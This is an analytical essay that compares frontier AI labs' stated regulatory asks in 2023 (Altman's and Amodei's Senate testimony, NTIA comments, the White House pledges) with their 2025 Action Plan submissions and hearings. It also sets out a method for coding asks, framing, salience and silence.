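# Measuring shifts in frontier AI labs' public policy positions, 2023 to 2025

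## The companies, the dates and what counts as a shift in position

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its research arm DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. All six state their views on AI regulation in hearings, letters and filings.

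In 2023 the leading labs asked Congress for oversight and signed safety pledges at the White House, but in 2025 most of them asked a new administration for lighter rules. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the think tank R Street, treats the change as part of a general "vibe shift" in American AI policy. Its evidence on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is two press descriptions of his manner and a few quotations from a single 2025 hearing. This suggests that something changed but doesn't show how much. How far did the labs' positions move, for which companies, and can the public record show it?

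### The companies and the records they leave

Of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides their models and products built on them. Google, Meta and Microsoft have older and larger businesses in advertising, software or cloud computing, and much of what they tell governments concerns those businesses. xAI did not launch publicly until July 2023, so it has no statement from that spring to compare with later ones.

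Published studies do not always group these six labs together. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read the 2025 submissions of sixteen "Big Tech" companies, including five of the six labs as well as Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin. xAI is not on the list, and the study classes any technology company outside the sixteen as "Small Tech", whatever its size. Findings about Big Tech therefore cannot be assumed to apply to frontier labs.

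Testimony is the most formal record that a lab leaves, and it can take several forms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of a hearing on 16 May 2023, contains Altman's sworn oral statement, a longer prepared statement, and his written answers to questions from four senators. A company's policy staff can draft and check a prepared statement line by line, but the senators chose the subjects of the written answers.

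Written comments are a company's replies to a government agency that has asked for views on a plan or rule. They are easier to compare than speeches because every respondent answers the same question by the same deadline. Letters on bills are narrower still, since the company has to take a view on the text of one bill. Lobbying filings, mainly the quarterly LD-2 report under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, list the subjects a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

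A lab also publishes material on its own website, including its safety framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the lab will then do. The lab can edit these pages at any time. The dates also need checking. OpenAI's copy of the May 2023 statement, Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is marked "Submitted: June 22, 2023", more than five weeks after the hearing. Anyone who collected dates automatically from the site would put the testimony in the wrong month.

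Companies write all of these records knowing they will be public. Their lobbyists may tell a senator's staff something different in private, and these records would not show it.

### From ChatGPT to the Action Plan

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman testified at a Senate hearing six months later. The hearing's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, called it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. On 21 July, seven companies had made voluntary pledges on safety, security and transparency, known as the 2023 White House commitments. By the end of October, 15 companies had made them, according to the White House fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

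Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure". It also required developers to report to the Department of Commerce on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

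Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A White House (2025) letter to the Speaker of the House attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148, signed that day. Trump's order of December 2025, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attributes it to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days after taking office. The text of 14179, in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports the letter, because it already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and required a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and an action plan within 180 days.

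The White House then asked the public what should be in the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), usually called the "Action Plan RFI", appeared on 6 February 2025 and closed on 15 March. Those dates give a comment period of a little over five weeks, though the White House (2025) said seven in its April announcement. NITRD, the federal office that coordinated the exercise, posted 10,068 responses after removing duplicate and non-responsive ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all replied. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reviewed a selection of the submissions and found that recurring subjects included energy, export controls and preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same matter.

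Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. On 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan rests on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy* (2025). Good Morning America (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions in it and described it as a break with Biden's "more safety-first" approach. The plan does not bind federal agencies, but IAPP's *AI in every home* notes that three executive orders issued alongside it do.

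The labs wrote their 2025 submissions after the government had announced the goal those submissions were supposed to serve, which complicates the rest of the analysis.

### Position, ask, framing and salience

People who speak of a company "changing its position" may mean any of several things.

An ask is a specific thing that a company requests of government. Five features describe it: the instrument, who is bound, what triggers it, how strongly it binds and who enforces it. In the reporting duty in Biden's order, for example, the instrument was a report, the duty bound developers, training above 10²⁶ operations triggered it, compliance was compulsory, and the Department of Commerce was in charge. A lab that once wanted Congress to write this duty into law and now wants the same report to be voluntary has changed its ask, even if it still praises "reporting".

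A position is a company's stated support for, opposition to or silence on a given policy proposal at a given date. Framing is the reasons and vocabulary the company uses to present the proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives an example from the labs' policy submissions, where the companies link rivalry with other countries to choices about domestic rules. Salience is how much of a company's statements is about a subject, whatever the company says about it.

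These can change separately. Suppose a company tells Congress in 2023, "To protect the public, Congress must require a licence for the most powerful AI models." In 2025 it repeats the statement with one change.

| What changes | The 2025 sentence | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "To stay ahead of China, Congress must require a licence for the most powerful AI models." | The ask, and the company's support for it |
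| Ask | "To protect the public, Congress must require published safety tests for the most powerful AI models." | The framing, and support for a binding rule |
| Position | "To protect the public, Congress must reject a licence for the most powerful AI models." | The ask under discussion, and the framing |
| Salience | The 2023 sentence word for word, now one line in fifteen pages where it once opened a short statement | Ask, position and framing |

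The change in the table's top row is a reframing, because the company gives new reasons for the same request. Replacing the licence with published tests is a substantive change. The company still supports a binding rule but no longer mentions licensing, and we can't tell from the sentence whether it would now oppose a licence or merely prefers something else.

Softening is a move to weaker wording about risk or obligation, such as from "must" to "may". A count of these words would not show whether a company has changed how strongly it urges a policy or changed the policy itself. If "Congress must require a licence" becomes "Congress may wish to require a licence", the company is pressing less hard for the same requirement. If "developers must obtain a licence" becomes "developers may obtain a licence", the company is proposing an optional scheme instead of a compulsory one.

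### What a measured shift requires

To measure a shift, a researcher needs a baseline, a later record comparable with it, and a rule for what counts as change.

The baseline is a dated document that records what the company wanted at the start. Altman's May 2023 testimony can serve as one for OpenAI, but not for the industry, because the only other company witness that day came from IBM. Spring 2023 may also have been an unusually favorable time for talk of regulation, since ChatGPT was new and senators were eager to act. A baseline from such a time will make almost any later statement look like a retreat.

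Comparability is the hardest of the requirements to meet. The two Senate hearings that R Street contrasts had the same star witness but little else in common. The 2023 hearing, before the Judiciary Committee, was titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The 2025 hearing, before the Commerce Committee, was titled "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Senator Ted Cruz, announced it as a search for ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". A witness will talk about restraints if senators ask about them. The Action Plan RFI has a similar slant. In the notice, the National Science Foundation said one aim of the plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". Some of the difference between a lab's 2023 and 2025 texts will therefore come from the question, and comparing the two texts alone will not show how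 much.

Comparing labs on the same occasions partly solves this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same RFI, so the wording of the question cannot by itself explain why their answers differ. Similarly, if one lab's statements moved much further than another's between the same two occasions, the change of occasion is a poor explanation for the gap. This method works only for companies that left records on both occasions, which rules out xAI for the first half of 2023. It also measures only relative movement, so it would show nothing if every lab adapted to the new audience to the same degree.

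Researchers should set the rule for what counts as a change before they read the later documents; otherwise they can too easily look for quotations that fit. A strict rule might count a substantive change only where at least one of the five features of an ask differs. A looser rule might also count a drop in salience. Both are defensible, but they will give different answers about the same company.

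A rule for identifying shifts in position cannot rely on vocabulary alone. When Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort the RFI responses, they had to tell it that people with opposed worldviews use words such as "governance" and "risk", and that it should consider why a writer uses them. The use of technical terms also varies. People who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were confused about how "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" relate to one another. If a lab writes "frontier models" in one document and "foundation models" in another, it may have changed its position on who would be bound, or the documents may simply have had different drafters.

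### What a company's silence can mean

If a lab asked for licensing in 2023 but did not mention it in its 2025 submission, it may have dropped the idea. It may also still want licensing but see no chance of it under the new government, or it may have left the subject to a trade association or run out of room. The RFI allowed each institution one response of at most 15 pages and asked for the "highest priority policy actions", so a company could leave out something it still wanted. But the RFI also listed "risks, regulation and governance" among the possible topics, so licensing was within its scope.

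In its roundup, Just Security named Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicit supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic is not on that list, but its absence does not show that it opposed preemption or that it had no view.

Researchers sometimes count a lack of public evidence as a failure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives IBM a failing mark on sharing information with government because the search found no sustained mechanism for doing so with its Granite models. This convention is reasonable for promises, since a company that has pledged to do something can fairly be expected to show that it did. It does not carry over to policy positions, because no lab promised to repeat its 2023 requests in every later document.

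It is safer to record silence as a separate category and then judge how strong it is as evidence in each case. It is stronger evidence when a witness avoided a senator's direct question, or when a company deleted a passage from an otherwise unchanged page. It is weak evidence in a short document about priorities, unless the company's other statements from the same months also omit the subject.

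## What the labs told Congress and the White House in 2023

Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 is the baseline for OpenAI. He asked for licensing, which is what people mostly remember, but the strength and scope of his request changed as the morning went on.

### Altman's licensing agency

In his opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Altman suggested only that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Later Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's answer contains his most specific asks:

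- A new federal agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Developers would have to show that a model passes safety tests before they deploy it. One example was a test of whether the model can copy itself and escape from the company's computers.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

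Altman had now said what kind of rule he wanted, who should enforce it and what the penalty should be, but not which models it should cover. Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any law would have to define this. Altman replied that the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, which could change as algorithms improve. He would have preferred a list of capabilities. Though reluctant to name any "off the cuff", he offered two: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He gave no figure for computing power, but President Biden's executive order set a computing threshold five months later.

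It is also unclear whether the licence would have applied to any model that existed at the time, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what such a scheme would look like, Altman said it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wanted lighter treatment for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects. Altman never specified the threshold at which a model would need a licence. If OpenAI later argued that current models need no licence, that would contradict his 2023 testimony only if those models had passed the threshold he had in mind.

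Altman was also inconsistent about when the rules should apply. In his opening statement, the licence covered "development and release". He spoke to Kennedy of tests before deployment, but told Senator Josh Hawley that what matters is safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". A rule that can stop a training run is much more restrictive than one that can only delay a launch. In the exchange with Hawley, he also rejected the six-month pause on training more powerful models that an open letter had called for that spring.

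Senators proposed much of what Altman supported that day. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should be licensed, and Altman said, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that independent labs should publish scorecards on models, and that a national privacy law would "be good". On liability, he accepted that companies need "clear responsibility" but proposed no rule. Counting every "yes" as a request will produce a longer list for the 2023 testimony than for any written submission, where nobody was prompting the company. It's better to count only what the witness proposed and to record agreement separately.

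The IBM witness, Christina Montgomery, answered differently about a new AI agency depending on how the question was put. IBM called for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could envision the need for a specialized, nimble agency alongside existing ones, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." Since one witness's answers can differ this much within a hearing, a similar difference between a 2023 hearing and a 2025 one is weak evidence of a shift.

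Altman's written answers offer a partial check. Kennedy's first written question, about the most important factors in AI legislation, was close to what he had asked aloud. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) began his reply of 22 June with existing law, which he said already applied to OpenAI's products, and looked forward to a "balanced approach". His spoken answer had begun with a new agency. The written reply opens more softly, but Kennedy had also asked a softer question, since "factors" invites principles more than the proposals invited by "king for a day". The different opening therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had withdrawn its call for an agency.

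### Amodei's compulsory tests

Ten weeks after Altman testified, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) asked the same subcommittee for compulsory testing and did not mention a licence. Amodei wrote that new models "should have to pass" a demanding set of safety tests, some while developers were still building them and some before release. This could work much like a licence for each model, since a developer could not release one that failed. But no agency would grant or revoke a company's general right to build models.

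Amodei gave more detail than Altman about the tests. He would give top priority to misuse in biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials, which he thought were both near and severe threats. The tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and whether a system can escape human control. Auditors would check models at regular points during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous capability before going further. Labs would also have to meet "stringent cybersecurity standards" for storing their models, to prevent theft.

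Amodei suggested the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the overseer, a more modest choice than the new regulator Altman proposed. He picked NIST because its mandate is measurement and evaluation, but he didn't explain how it would block a release. He also asked Congress to fund research on testing, a science he described as in its infancy.

Amodei's wording was also inconsistent. In one passage he wrote that models "should have to pass" the tests, but in another that "legislation could go further" than the White House commitments by mandating them. He applied the testing regime to "new and more powerful models" in one line and to "all models" a few lines later. Anyone coding the statement has to decide which version counts as Anthropic's position. The stronger version seems the better reading, because Amodei went on to defend its cost. He wrote that rigorous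 standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Altman, by contrast, had warned that a new agency could slow American industry while China pulled ahead.

Amodei's case rested mainly on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI systems could supply steps in causing biological harm that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, Amodei saw a substantial risk that systems two to three years later could fill in all of them. He described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so readers of the testimony can't check the finding. The forecast, made in July 2023, is still useful for measuring change because it pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. A company that still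 believed it would have had more reason to ask for testing in 2025 than in 2023.

### Written comments and the other labs

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at the third hearing in the series, in September 2023. No serving executive of Google or Meta appeared at any of the six hearings, so evidence of their positions has to come from other records.

In its May policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft proposed a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Its position was close to that of OpenAI, in which it had invested.

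The best record in writing from that spring is the set of comments submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. In April 2023 the NTIA asked how government could hold AI developers to account, and it took comments until 12 June. Like the Action Plan submissions of 2025, the comments are written answers to a common set of questions, so they are more comparable to those submissions than testimony is. The NTIA's questions had their own slant, though, because asking about accountability encourages proposals for audits.

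In its NTIA comment, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Altman's main request was therefore company policy, not something a senator had prompted him to say.

Anthropic asked for less in its June comment than Amodei did in his July testimony. The comment called for developers to disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, and for outside experts to test models before release. But it proposed waiting to mandate evaluation against a risk threshold until research had established one. Six weeks later, Amodei testified that models should have to pass tests before release. Any retreat in Anthropic's 2025 submission will therefore look larger if a researcher compares it with the testimony rather than the comment.

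Google opposed a single AI regulator from the start. In its comment, it favoured a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which NIST would advise the regulators that already oversee medicine, finance and other sectors. If Google resisted a central licensing agency in 2025, that would not be a shift in its position. Meta, which released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download in July 2023, made no comparable call for licensing. The common account that the AI industry asked to be regulated in 2023 fits OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic much better than Google or Meta.

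### The White House commitments

All five of these labs signed the White House commitments of July 2023. The commitments contain eight pledges, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The number of indicators per pledge is a rough measure of how detailed that pledge is.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | Indicators | How precise |
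|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks | 3 | Lists the risks but sets no pass mark |
| Information sharing | To tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 | Calls for a forum or mechanism, but leaves open how much to share |
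| Model security | To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders | 3 | Names types of protection but no required level |
| Outside reporting | To reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | Easy to check, since a bounty program either exists or doesn't |
| Provenance | To help people tell when audio or visual content comes from AI | 4 | Fairly specific, but leaves out text |
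| Public reporting | To publish capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety results | 7 | The most detailed pledge |
| Research on societal risks | To empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 4 | Companies "commit generally", so almost any effort would count |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | 3 | Sets no amount of support |

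These pledges describe what the companies would do themselves, not what they wanted government to require. Because the signatories agreed to the same text, the pledges don't show any difference between, for example, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei's testimony four days later is more informative here because he treated the pledges as a minimum and told Congress that it could make the testing compulsory.

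The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. On the day of signing, it therefore applied to no released model. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The new wording would cover models that the July text left out, such as one that beat its developer's previous best but not GPT-4.

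The pledges have no fixed end date. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They did not specify whose regulations, so a company could argue that its pledges no longer applied once a state law or the EU's AI Act took effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the pledges, which were separate from it. The White House created no means of monitoring whether companies kept them.

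### How the hearings framed AI

The reasons witnesses gave also belong in the baseline. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media, then coded the testimony statement by statement, mostly in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into themes. Leach looked for shared assumptions about AI, especially ones that serve the industry while appearing to serve the public interest.

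Witnesses and senators both repeatedly assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American AI companies were advancing the nation's values and interests against foreign rivals. Leach calls the last assumption "AI nationalism". Senators also tended to drop the industry's caveats. For example, Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

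The study gives good examples of these ideas but doesn't show how common they were. Leach coded alone, reports no check by a second coder and gives no count of passages for each theme. The numbers are also inconsistent in one place, where the study counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants" although 21 people testified.

A larger problem is that coding for themes can miss what a witness asked for. Leach illustrates AI nationalism with Altman's wish that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers, and reads it as a case for "unfettered AI development". But the transcript shows that later in the same answer, Altman proposes a threshold above which systems "need to be licensed in a very intense way". Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability led participants to rule out any regulation that would slow AI down.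 That may be fair to Altman and Blumenthal, whom Leach discusses at that point, but Amodei explicitly accepted a slowdown in his written statement for the second hearing.

Leach's findings help with dating because they show that competition with China was already a standard theme in 2023. A lab that mentions it in 2025 has not necessarily changed its framing, but it may be drawing a different conclusion. Amodei argued in 2023 that export controls and better security would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He was using the rivalry to argue for domestic rules. A company that cites the same rivalry as a reason to avoid domestic rules has changed its argument, even if it uses the same words.

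### The asks of 2023

The table lists each lab's main request, using its written comment or policy paper where testimony is missing or incomplete. xAI has no row because it had only just launched.

| Company | Ask | Who it would bind, and the trigger | Strength | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licence, safety tests and independent audits | Developers above a threshold of computing power or capability, with no figure given; probably not the models of 2023 | Compulsory, with loss of the licence as a penalty | A new agency |
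| Anthropic | Safety tests during training and before release; cybersecurity standards | Developers of "new and more powerful" models, with no threshold | Compulsory in most passages | NIST |
| Microsoft | Licence for models and data centers | Developers of highly capable models and operators of the data centers that run them | Compulsory | A new agency |
| Google | Sector rules, with central technical advice | Depends on the sector and use | Depends on the sector | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST |
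| Meta | No specific ask beyond the White House pledges | Signatories, for models beyond the July 2023 frontier | Voluntary | None |

The trigger column is the weakest part of this baseline because no company gave a number in its testimony. If a company later proposed a precise threshold, there is no way to tell whether it was stricter or looser than what the company meant in 2023.

The audience was also unusually receptive. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman had little to lose by agreeing with Graham, who had just compared AI to nuclear power and wanted a licensing body for it. But Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman's and Amodei's requests for regulators are a little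 more credible because at least some of the panel would have been happy to hear otherwise.

The subcommittee also had no draft licensing law for frontier models before it, so Altman had no such bill to support or oppose. Senator Peter Welch planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission. When Altman hesitated over thresholds, Ossoff reassured him, "You're not making law." A company risks little by supporting a licence in principle when no text sets the fee, the waiting time or the grounds for refusal. If it later opposes a particular bill, it may have changed its mind, or it may have supported licensing only on different terms.

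## What the labs asked for in their 2025 submissions and testimony

The Action Plan RFI let the labs put their requests in writing again, 21 months after the NTIA comments of June 2023. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March in ten pages. OpenAI (2025) replied a week later and used all 15 pages that the RFI allowed. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date as OpenAI's letter and is 12 pages long. Anthropic wrote nothing about preemption, liability or copyright, and lack of room does not explain this because its reply was five pages under the limit.

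### The requests, subject by subject

The table lists the three labs' requests, with page numbers from each submission. Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. A model card is a short public document about what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary, through one "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department (p. 6) | Government capacity to test any powerful model; compulsory testing by developers if evidence shows critical risks (pp. 3–4) | Voluntary evaluations led by Commerce and NIST (p. 10) |
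| Preemption | Relief from state rules on frontier model security for companies that join the federal partnership (pp. 6–7) | Nothing | Federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models (p. 5) |
| Liability | "Liability protections" for the same companies (pp. 6–7) | Nothing | Responsibility for whoever controls each step; none for developers when customers misuse a model (p. 11) |
| Transparency | Protection for information that companies share with government (p. 6) | Encouragement for companies to reach a common standard of disclosure (p. 10) | Model cards and technical reports; no mandates that expose trade secrets or help attackers (p. 11) |
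| Copyright | Government support for fair use in training (pp. 10–11) | Nothing | Fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (p. 5) |
| Energy | Faster permits, a transmission act and public finance (pp. 11–13) | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 (pp. 6–7) | Permitting and transmission reform (p. 3) |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval and custom models for classified work (pp. 14–15) | AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video (pp. 7–8) | Faster approval and products from several vendors that work together (pp. 8–9) |

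Meta gave the text of its submission to the author of the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta spent most of the submission defending open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, Meta also asked that federal agencies use open models wherever possible and that Washington deal with differing state rules, which Meta said would raise the cost of compliance.

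PYMNTS lists Microsoft's requests as a modernized electric grid, permits for data centers, access to publicly funded data for training, laws against deepfake fraud, and a national effort to train workers. The list omits the licence that Microsoft proposed in 2023, but this is weak evidence that the company had dropped the proposal, since a summary in four bullet points could easily leave it out.

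On export controls, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales, OpenAI wanted more countries in the least restricted group, and Google warned against burdens on American cloud providers.

The labs came closest to agreement on energy and government purchasing, where they wanted more from the state, so "deregulation" is a poor label for their 2025 requests as a whole. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. OpenAI supported tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centers. It also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize certain orders, to get turbines and transformers sooner. In a further submission to the White House in October, OpenAI (2025) asked for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year.

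Some of these requests would also help one company against its rivals. OpenAI complained that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, takes 12 to 18 months. One of its suggested criteria for a faster route was having a model in the top 20 of a recognized benchmark, which an established lab would meet more easily than a newcomer. Google wanted the government to combat "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and to require open data standards in the government's own cloud systems. Both companies were willing to propose requirements that suited them. OpenAI even suggested requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute" (p. 13), the clearest domestic duty on AI companies in its letter.

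### OpenAI's bargain and Anthropic's condition

OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership in which a company would tell the government about its models' risks and capabilities and could choose to test them in secure federal facilities. In return, the company would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on frontier model security. OpenAI's example of such a law was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor had vetoed it the previous September. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preempting state laws would require an act of Congress.

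OpenAI's specific proposal to displace state law covers rules on the security of frontier models and protects only "participating companies". OpenAI began by complaining of 781 AI bills in the states, most of which would have nothing to do with frontier security. It cited that number as a reason for the proposal, not as a list of laws to override, so the narrow reading is safer for coding its position. The exchange would still leave a participating lab with no compulsory safety rules specific to frontier models, since the state rules would no longer apply and the federal scheme would be optional. The 2025 request with the most legal force would have bound the states, whereas OpenAI's main request in 2023 would have bound developers.

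It is tempting to set this against a demand from Anthropic for mandatory national-security testing, but Anthropic attached a condition. If there is evidence of critical national security risks, it wrote, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks" (p. 3). Before anyone could make that decision, the government would need the means to gather and weigh the evidence. Anthropic's immediate requests were therefore for capacity:

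- The government would preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements with the labs.
- NIST would develop national security evaluations and a protocol for using them.
- Federal testers would get classified computing facilities and a team with both technical and security expertise.

Anthropic also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in supporting aspects of biological weapons development. It had found that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. But Anthropic added that R1 had no capabilities of direct national security relevance, and it never said that the evidence so far justified compulsory testing.

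This request is weaker in three ways than Amodei's testimony of July 2023, which was Anthropic's strongest statement that year. Amodei attached no such condition. He wanted models to *pass* the tests, whereas the 2025 text would only require developers to run them and does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly. His tests could also have covered bias, privacy and misinformation, while the 2025 request covers only national security. The request is much closer to Anthropic's most cautious statement of 2023, its written comment of June, which also put off compulsory evaluation until research had established a risk threshold.

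Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the company was presenting AI risk in national security terms to reach an unsympathetic administration. That may be right, but biology and cyberattacks were already at the top of Amodei's list of risks in 2023, and the change was mostly in what Anthropic left out.

Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed in substance. Anthropic left open the possibility of a compulsory federal duty and did not ask for relief from state law, while OpenAI asked for that relief and proposed a voluntary federal scheme. Both agreed that the government should be able to test models. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as the government's point of contact for AI companies, and Google also wanted federal experts to evaluate frontier models for biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

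### Liability, disclosure and copyright

Google gave the fullest account of who should be liable when AI causes harm. It argued that the company with the most control over a step in developing or using AI should be responsible for that step. Because developers often cannot see how customers use their models, Google proposed that developers provide documentation and customers manage the risks of use. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. The general rule does not fully support this conclusion, because developers control some things that affect misuse, such as how readily a model helps with a dangerous request.

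Google's submission included another testing proposal that would reduce the number of official tests. A company would cooperate with its home government on a narrow set of national security assessments, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". American labs would then face official testing only from the US government, and that testing would be voluntary.

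On disclosure, Anthropic asked the administration in March only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models. It went further in July, when *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the finished plan, called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step. A researcher who read only the March submission would underestimate how much disclosure Anthropic wanted in 2025.

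A company's silence on copyright can also be misread, because a coalition may speak for it. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google argued, on more commercial grounds, that copyright exceptions spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Anthropic did not mention copyright in its letter. But AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sent its own response, which stressed the "essential role" of existing copyright law in innovation.

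The same caution applies to safety. *FMF Response* (2025) came from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading labs that works on managing the most significant risks from frontier models. A lab that wrote little about those risks may have left them to the Forum. Coders should use a separate column for what a company's associations asked for, since members may not agree with all of it.

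### Altman before two committees

Altman's Senate testimony on 8 May 2025 nearly repeats the 2023 measurement, with the same speaker in the same chamber, but the committee and the other witnesses were very different. In 2023 he testified before a Democratic-majority Judiciary subcommittee, alongside IBM's Montgomery and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. In 2025 he testified before the Republican-controlled Commerce Committee, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-center company CoreWeave, with no outside critic to argue for tighter rules.

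According to press reports of the hearing, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful systems. Two years earlier, when Kennedy asked him what rules he would prefer, Altman's first suggestion was an agency that could grant and withdraw licences.

We can't tell how complete Altman's reversal was from the word "disastrous" alone. If the senator asked about approval for the most capable models, Altman was opposing what he had once proposed, but if the question was about AI systems in general, he could reject that and still favor a license for a few models above a high threshold. He could also have called a scheme disastrous more readily if the senator had described it in loaded terms, for example as heavy-handed or European. Anyone coding the exchange should therefore copy the senator's question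 from the official transcript along with the answer.

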